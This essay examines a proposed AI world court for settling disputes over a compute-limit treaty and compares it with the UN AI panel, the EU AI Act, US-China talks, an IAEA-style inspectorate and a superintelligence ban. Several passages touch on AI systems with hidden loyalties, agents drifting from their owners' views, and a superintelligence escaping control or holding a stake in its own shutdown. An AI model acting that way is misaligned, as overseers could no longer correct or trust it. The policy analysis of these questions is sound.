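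States could measure how often the judges make the same mistakes before appointing any of them. They would give two judges 1,000 questions with known answers, such as the number of chips in data centres that inspectors had already visited. Suppose each judge got 100 wrong. Both would be wrong on about 10 questions if their errors were independent, on 100 if their errors were identical, and on about 55 if they acted as one judge on half the questions and independently on the rest. The result would apply only to questions of that kind, since there is no answer key for the meaning of a treaty.

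Current models would probably make some of the same errors. The seven models in Jensen and colleagues' foreign policy test often leaned the same way. If most writing about the Spratly Islands favours one claimant, models trained by three different companies may all favour it too. The panel should therefore include systems from rival countries, with training data as different as possible, although this would not protect against an error that nearly everybody makes.

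A panel of three AI judges would also make correction less disruptive. SunStar's *ICC removes chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reports that Khan's two deputies went on running the prosecutor's office after his dismissal, and that the ICC said its work continued without disruption. Similarly, a council that suspected one of the AI judges could suspend it and let a reserve system take its place, so it wouldn't have to either keep a faulty court running or shut it down. But B would probably demand the suspension of any judge that voted against it, so a suspension should not affect cases the judge had already begun to hear unless the human appeal judges agreed.

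## How the idea compares with other ways of governing AI internationally

Even if a council can suspend an AI judge, the AI still decides the cases. In the institutions that governments have built so far, and in most proposals for new ones, people make the decisions about AI. An AI world court has to be compared with these alternatives, including on what they could do about B's two training runs.

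### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership and very little power. In 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue open to every member state and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence about AI but don't tell governments what to do. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

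Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel must balance two demands to keep its authority and survive. Governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence. A commentary published on Singapore Law Watch concedes that the UN moves slowly, but notes that the Dialogue gives every country a seat, which no club of powerful states or companies can offer. In the compute treaty case, the panel could explain why merging two models might produce a more capable one, but it couldn't enter B's data centre, and its reports would probably arrive long after a 100-day training run had finished.

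The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Pearce counts it among recent measures that mostly set out general principles. A country doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and B would surely claim this exemption for its most advanced model. If two countries disagree about what the convention means, they must negotiate or settle the matter in some other peaceful way, so A couldn't use the convention to take B to court.

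The European Union has much stronger powers, but only over its own market. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the compute treaty's limit. The maker must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine the model and order the maker to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the maker can appeal to the EU's courts.

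If B's developer sold its model in Europe, the Commission could act without B's consent, but it couldn't stop B from using the model at home. The Act would also help A because its human drafters closed most of the loophole for merged training runs. Its threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, which makes it hard to argue that two merged runs count separately.

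The United States and China matter more than any of these bodies' other members. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore cover about nine tenths of that capacity, far more than a treaty joined by every other country.

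In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

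Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying the agreement covered "major" military operations, which would leave out smaller ones. That week, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

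If A and B were these two countries, A could use the channel to ask B about the training run, but it isn't clear that B would have to answer. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. A training run above a limit might not count as an incident, because nothing has gone wrong yet. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

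An AI world court would be even less likely. In Shenzhen, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so he would have a reason to object to an AI judge. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, which would give him a reason to object to the court itself.

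Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce those promises in court. If B's developer had signed something similar, its auditor might discover the merged model and tell the company's board, but A might never hear about it.

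### Inspectors, a laboratory and prosecutors

Several governments and politicians want something firmer. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants the framework in place by the following year, with independent oversight. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for measures that include an international AI agency.

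People who propose an agency usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. A post on Völkerrechtsblog argues that states created the IAEA when national regulation proved too limited for nuclear technology, and that AI now needs an institution of its own. According to the post, China was the first major power to formally propose one, in July 2025.

A state under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, cameras and samples. If they can't confirm it, the agency's board of 35 governments can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. Under a similar arrangement for compute, B would declare its chips and large training runs. Inspectors would count the chips and compare B's logs with its electricity use, so they might well be able to tell whether half the chips had been serving customers.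 The board would then vote on whether the merged runs counted as one, and A and B would both lobby its members.

Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, notes that nuclear experts have cautioned against copying the IAEA because nuclear technology and AI differ. One difference is that enriched uranium leaves particles an inspector can pick up on a cotton swab years later, while a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. Inspectors checking chips would therefore depend heavily on B's own records.

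A joint laboratory would try to prevent the dispute. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of research machines. Each member has one vote on its governing council. Llerena's article lists several proposals for joint AI research, including one from 2019 for a politically neutral hub. A more ambitious version would move all the most advanced training to one place, and the compute treaty could then forbid runs above 10²⁷ operations anywhere else.

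B would have less reason to cheat, since it could share in the laboratory's models. But A would still need to detect secret runs, and somebody would have to decide whether two smaller runs outside the laboratory counted as one. The laboratory also could not easily be as open as CERN, which can publish its results because a new particle gives nobody power over anyone else. A laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable AI would raise the same worries as the multilateral project that Forethought describes.

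Earlier attempts to put a powerful technology under international control aren't encouraging. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review of three books on technology and power, recounts how internationalists in Britain and the United States sought an international air force to keep the peace, and later international control of atomic energy. Both plans failed, though more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power survived. An international AI inspectorate therefore seems more achievable than an international AI laboratory with a monopoly. Many of the plans for a global air force also assumed that one country's planes, usually the proposer's own, would fly under the international flag. States should expect a country that offers to host the world's AI judge to seek a similar advantage.

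Under complementarity, the principle that Pearce would borrow from the International Criminal Court, national authorities would act first. This would work well if a private company had trained the model against the wishes of B's government, because B's prosecutors could seize the servers and question the engineers. If the government had ordered the training run, its prosecutors would probably do nothing, and an international prosecutor would have to take over without a police force of her own. Pearce admits that exceeding a training limit may seem far less wicked than genocide, and he thinks states are unlikely to let an international criminal court deal with dangerous AI development at all.

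Some of these proposals could rely on trade for enforcement. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose argument PYMNTS summarises, want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. At the Barbados summit, President Macron of France proposed something similar for a set of principles signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. B could still use its model at home, but its developer would lose customers in every country that took part.

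All of these institutions need rules to apply, and few binding ones exist. Koh and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that the industry leaders' own warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In the compute treaty case, the lack of a definition of "single training run" would cause trouble for all of these institutions, so lawyers could probably help most by writing one.

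### The court beside its rivals

The table below compares the main arrangements with an AI court that can bind its members but can't enforce its own rulings. The comparison assumes the court has the council and human appeal judges described earlier. The last four rows are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who authorises it | What it decides | Who can overrule it | Means of enforcement | What happens if it errs |
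|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI world court | States that ratify its treaty | Whether a member broke the treaty | Human appeal judges, on the treaty's meaning | Pressure from other members | People may not recognise the error |
| UN panel and Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Nothing binding | Any government can ignore it | None | Governments may act on bad advice, and a later report can correct it |
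| EU AI Act | EU governments and the European Parliament | Which models companies may sell in the EU | EU courts | Fines and removal from the market | A court can cancel the decision |
| US–China dialogue | The two presidents | Whatever both accept | Either government | None | A misunderstanding could continue or get worse |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | How each company controls itself | The companies | Bad publicity | Outsiders may never find out |
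| Inspectorate like the IAEA | States that ratify its treaty | Whether a state's declaration is true | Its board of governments | Referral to the Security Council | Later inspections may reveal it |
| Laboratory like CERN | Its member states | Which models to train | Its governing council | Control of its own chips | Every member may get the same faulty model |
| Court like the ICC | States that ratify its treaty | Whether a person or company is guilty | Appeal judges | Members' police and courts | An appeal can cancel the verdict |
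| Ban on superintelligence | Parliaments and international agreements | Which AI nobody may build | The same parliaments | Export controls and sanctions | Parliaments can repeal a needless ban, but a missed project may be irreversible |

A treaty could authorise an AI court as formally as it could an inspectorate. Human-run bodies would still have a clearer mandate, because legislators who create an inspectorate know roughly what inspectors will do, but nobody can predict how a superintelligence will interpret a treaty in twenty years. The UN panel and the European Commission also already have authority, while no state has given any to an AI court.

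The human bodies are mostly weak, though. The European Union is the only existing body in the table that can take something away from an unwilling company, and all it can take away is access to one market. An inspectorate's board could refer B to the Security Council, where a veto might block action. A binding AI court would depend on the same governments for enforcement, so it would be about as weak as the inspectorate. People who want the court because existing institutions lack force would need the enforcing version, which is much harder to justify.

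Many of the human-run bodies also leave out most of the world. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations study of the most prominent efforts to govern AI internationally, which found that the rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of them and more than a hundred other states belonged to none. A small country without an AI industry might fear that B's model will be used against it. It can speak in the UN Dialogue, but the Dialogue decides nothing. It has no part in the talks between the United States and China, which may decide a good deal. As a member of the compute treaty, it could take B to an AI court and perhaps win.

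That small country might reasonably prefer a court it didn't fully understand to a deal between two foreign presidents. The AI court fails several of Rost's tests, but outsiders would have no way to control the deal either, so it would be unfair to reject the court for missing a standard that the alternatives also miss.

However, much of the court's advantage here comes from the treaty, so human judges with an AI adviser could also hear the small country's case. They are a much stronger alternative to the court than anything in the table.

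The last column also favours human bodies. For years the IAEA's inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Anyone could then understand the mistake, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a stricter model agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites. An AI court's members could learn in the same way from its failure to detect a secret training run, but they might never agree that it had made a mistake if it misread the treaty.

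### AI finds the facts and people decide

States could give an AI system the parts of the job that people can check, and make the final decision themselves. Lee observes in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that regulators have generally treated AI this way, as a tool whose users remain responsible for the final decision. He adds that this keeps accountability fairly simple, but works only as long as the AI stays within the limits that people set. The AI could also end up ruling if the people in charge approve whatever it tells them.

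In the compute treaty case, the system would first have to notice the training run. On A's figures, B performed about 0.035 × 10²⁷ operations a day and so passed the limit on day 29. Suppose an AI system that tracks chip sales and electricity use flags the training run on day 10. Inspectors arrive on day 20, and on day 25 a panel of three human judges orders B to pause while they consider the case. By then B would have performed about 0.86 × 10²⁷ operations and would not yet have broken the treaty, even if everything A said was true.

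Human judges can work that fast when they only have to preserve the situation. The International Court of Justice issued its 1999 order about the German citizen's execution one day after Germany's request. This weakens the argument that only a machine could rule in time, provided the judges get the facts quickly.

The second job is verification, and AI could inspect logs that B can't safely show to human inspectors. Foreign engineers who read them might learn how B trains its models and remember it afterwards. B could instead let an AI system that both sides had examined read the logs inside the data centre, answer five yes-or-no questions and then be erased. The questions might include whether half the chips served customers and whether anyone merged the two models. Five such answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities (2⁵), far too few to convey a training method.

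Both sides would have to trust this system, and B could show it false logs. Inspectors could catch some false logs by comparing the system's answers with electricity meter readings. But a hidden loyalty in this system would do less damage than one in a judge, because the system would only answer a few factual questions and would not help decide what to do about the answers.

The system's third job could be to draft several definitions of "single training run" and work out what each would mean for every member. B would have kept the treaty if each run counted separately, but broken it if runs counted together whenever someone merged the resulting models. A third definition might add up everything a developer trained in a year, which would also put B in breach but might do the same to half the other members. The members would choose a definition knowing its consequences, and it would bind them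 because they had agreed to it.

Whoever writes a list of options has some power over the result, as does whoever sets the order of votes in the river example, so A and B should be able to add their own definitions. The list's writer still has much less power than a judge, since the members could reject the whole list.

A correct finding doesn't guarantee that governments will act on it. In March 2003 the IAEA's director reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. Some governments would ignore an AI fact-finder too, however good its record, and leaving the final decision to a human body makes that easy. A binding ruling from an AI court would be harder to ignore, although governments have ignored binding rulings from the International Court of Justice.

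### AI that works for citizens

In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes giving citizens and their representatives AI tools that help them understand politics and act more effectively. He says he doesn't mean a system that solves politics for us, and that many political conflicts come from differences in values that no amount of intelligence can remove.

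His plan has three layers. In the first, AI informs people, much as cheap printed books once did. In the second, each person has an AI delegate that follows public meetings, suggests how to vote and sends comments to officials. In the third, rules stop the companies behind the AI from controlling the other two layers.

These tools could help when a government might sign a treaty without its citizens understanding or wanting it. Before B ratified the compute treaty, its citizens could ask their delegates what they would have to give up under the limit, and the delegates could send their objections to parliament. The tools wouldn't decide whether B had broken the treaty, but after a ruling, the delegates could explain which part of it depended on chips and which on the meaning of a phrase.

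Hall's own experiments show how much work remains. When his group gave AI agents repetitive, grinding tasks, the agents more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists, so a delegate might not keep its owner's views for long. In a test of AI recommendations on shareholder votes, small changes in a proposal's wording reversed the advice. When he asked AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance.

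Ownership may be the hardest problem, because a company can alter its agents at any time. Citizens of B might well use delegates built by the company that trained the disputed model, and so would be asking that company's product whether the company should have to switch its model off. Hall wants technical guarantees that an agent follows its user's instructions, and a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's to a client. He also suggests that companies could accept outside reviewers with the power to halt their work if their competitors do the same.

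### A ban would leave no judge to appoint

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti points to a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to press for an international ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced similar legislation.

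Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. In an earlier essay for Persuasion, he argues that they could do this because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The largest data centres also use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Members could respond to a violation with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

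An effective ban on superintelligence would leave the AI world court with no superintelligent system to appoint as judge. The compute treaty raises a similar problem. Training the court's own system might well take more than 10²⁷ operations, in which case the members would have to exempt their judge from the limit it was supposed to enforce. If they had set the limit because they feared what larger models could do, the exemption would allow the kind of model they feared. States could avoid this only by using a system below the limit, which might not be superintelligent.

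Supporters of the ban and supporters of the court disagree mainly about whether people can control a superintelligence. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, whereas much of the case for a court relies on Rost's assumption that the system is minimally aligned. If Miotti is right, nobody should build the court. If researchers later find a reliable method of control, parliaments could repeal the ban. The harm would be limited to the delay, during which people might have died of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

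The ban on superintelligence would still need someone to settle disputes. Miotti describes superintelligence as AI that is powerful enough to outcompete humanity and beyond human control. Inspectors can't measure either property before the system exists, so states would need to limit something measurable, such as training compute, and agree on what counts as a single training run. Under Miotti's plan, each member of the coalition would apparently judge for itself, so a member would decide whether another country had cheated and then help to punish it. Human judges, assisted by fact-finding AI systems that fall below the ban's limit, would be fairer and would make the sanctions easier for neutral countries to support.

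A ban may also get harder to enforce. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could eventually make monitoring impossible. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a developer could match a run of 10²⁷ operations with about 3 × 10²⁵, and a data centre of 31,000 chips could do what once took a million. The members could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch far more buildings and interfere with far more ordinary research.

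This is one reason to plan for failure as well. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises an essay in which the legal scholar Jon Truby argues for such a plan. Truby wants a framework backed by the United Nations, with agreed warning signs, measures for shutting a system down and a single authorised channel for communicating with it. Otherwise, governments and companies might each try to contain the system or bargain with it on their own. He also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity in such talks.

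Most of a plan like this would also help to enforce the ban. Inspectors who knew the warning signs could stop a project earlier, and a rehearsed shutdown would work on an illegal model of any size. Supporters of a ban might worry that the plan makes failure look acceptable, but that risk seems small given its use in enforcement. The plan would be much less useful if governments wrote it after the ban had failed, when some of them might already be relying on the system's advice.

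In Truby's emergency, humanity negotiates with a superintelligence that nobody has appointed as a judge. It might still offer to settle disputes caused by its arrival, and frightened governments might accept. Their signatures would be poor evidence of consent if they thought they could not refuse. The emergency plan should name the people who would decide whether a warning sign had appeared and whether to order a shutdown, because the system would have an interest in both decisions.
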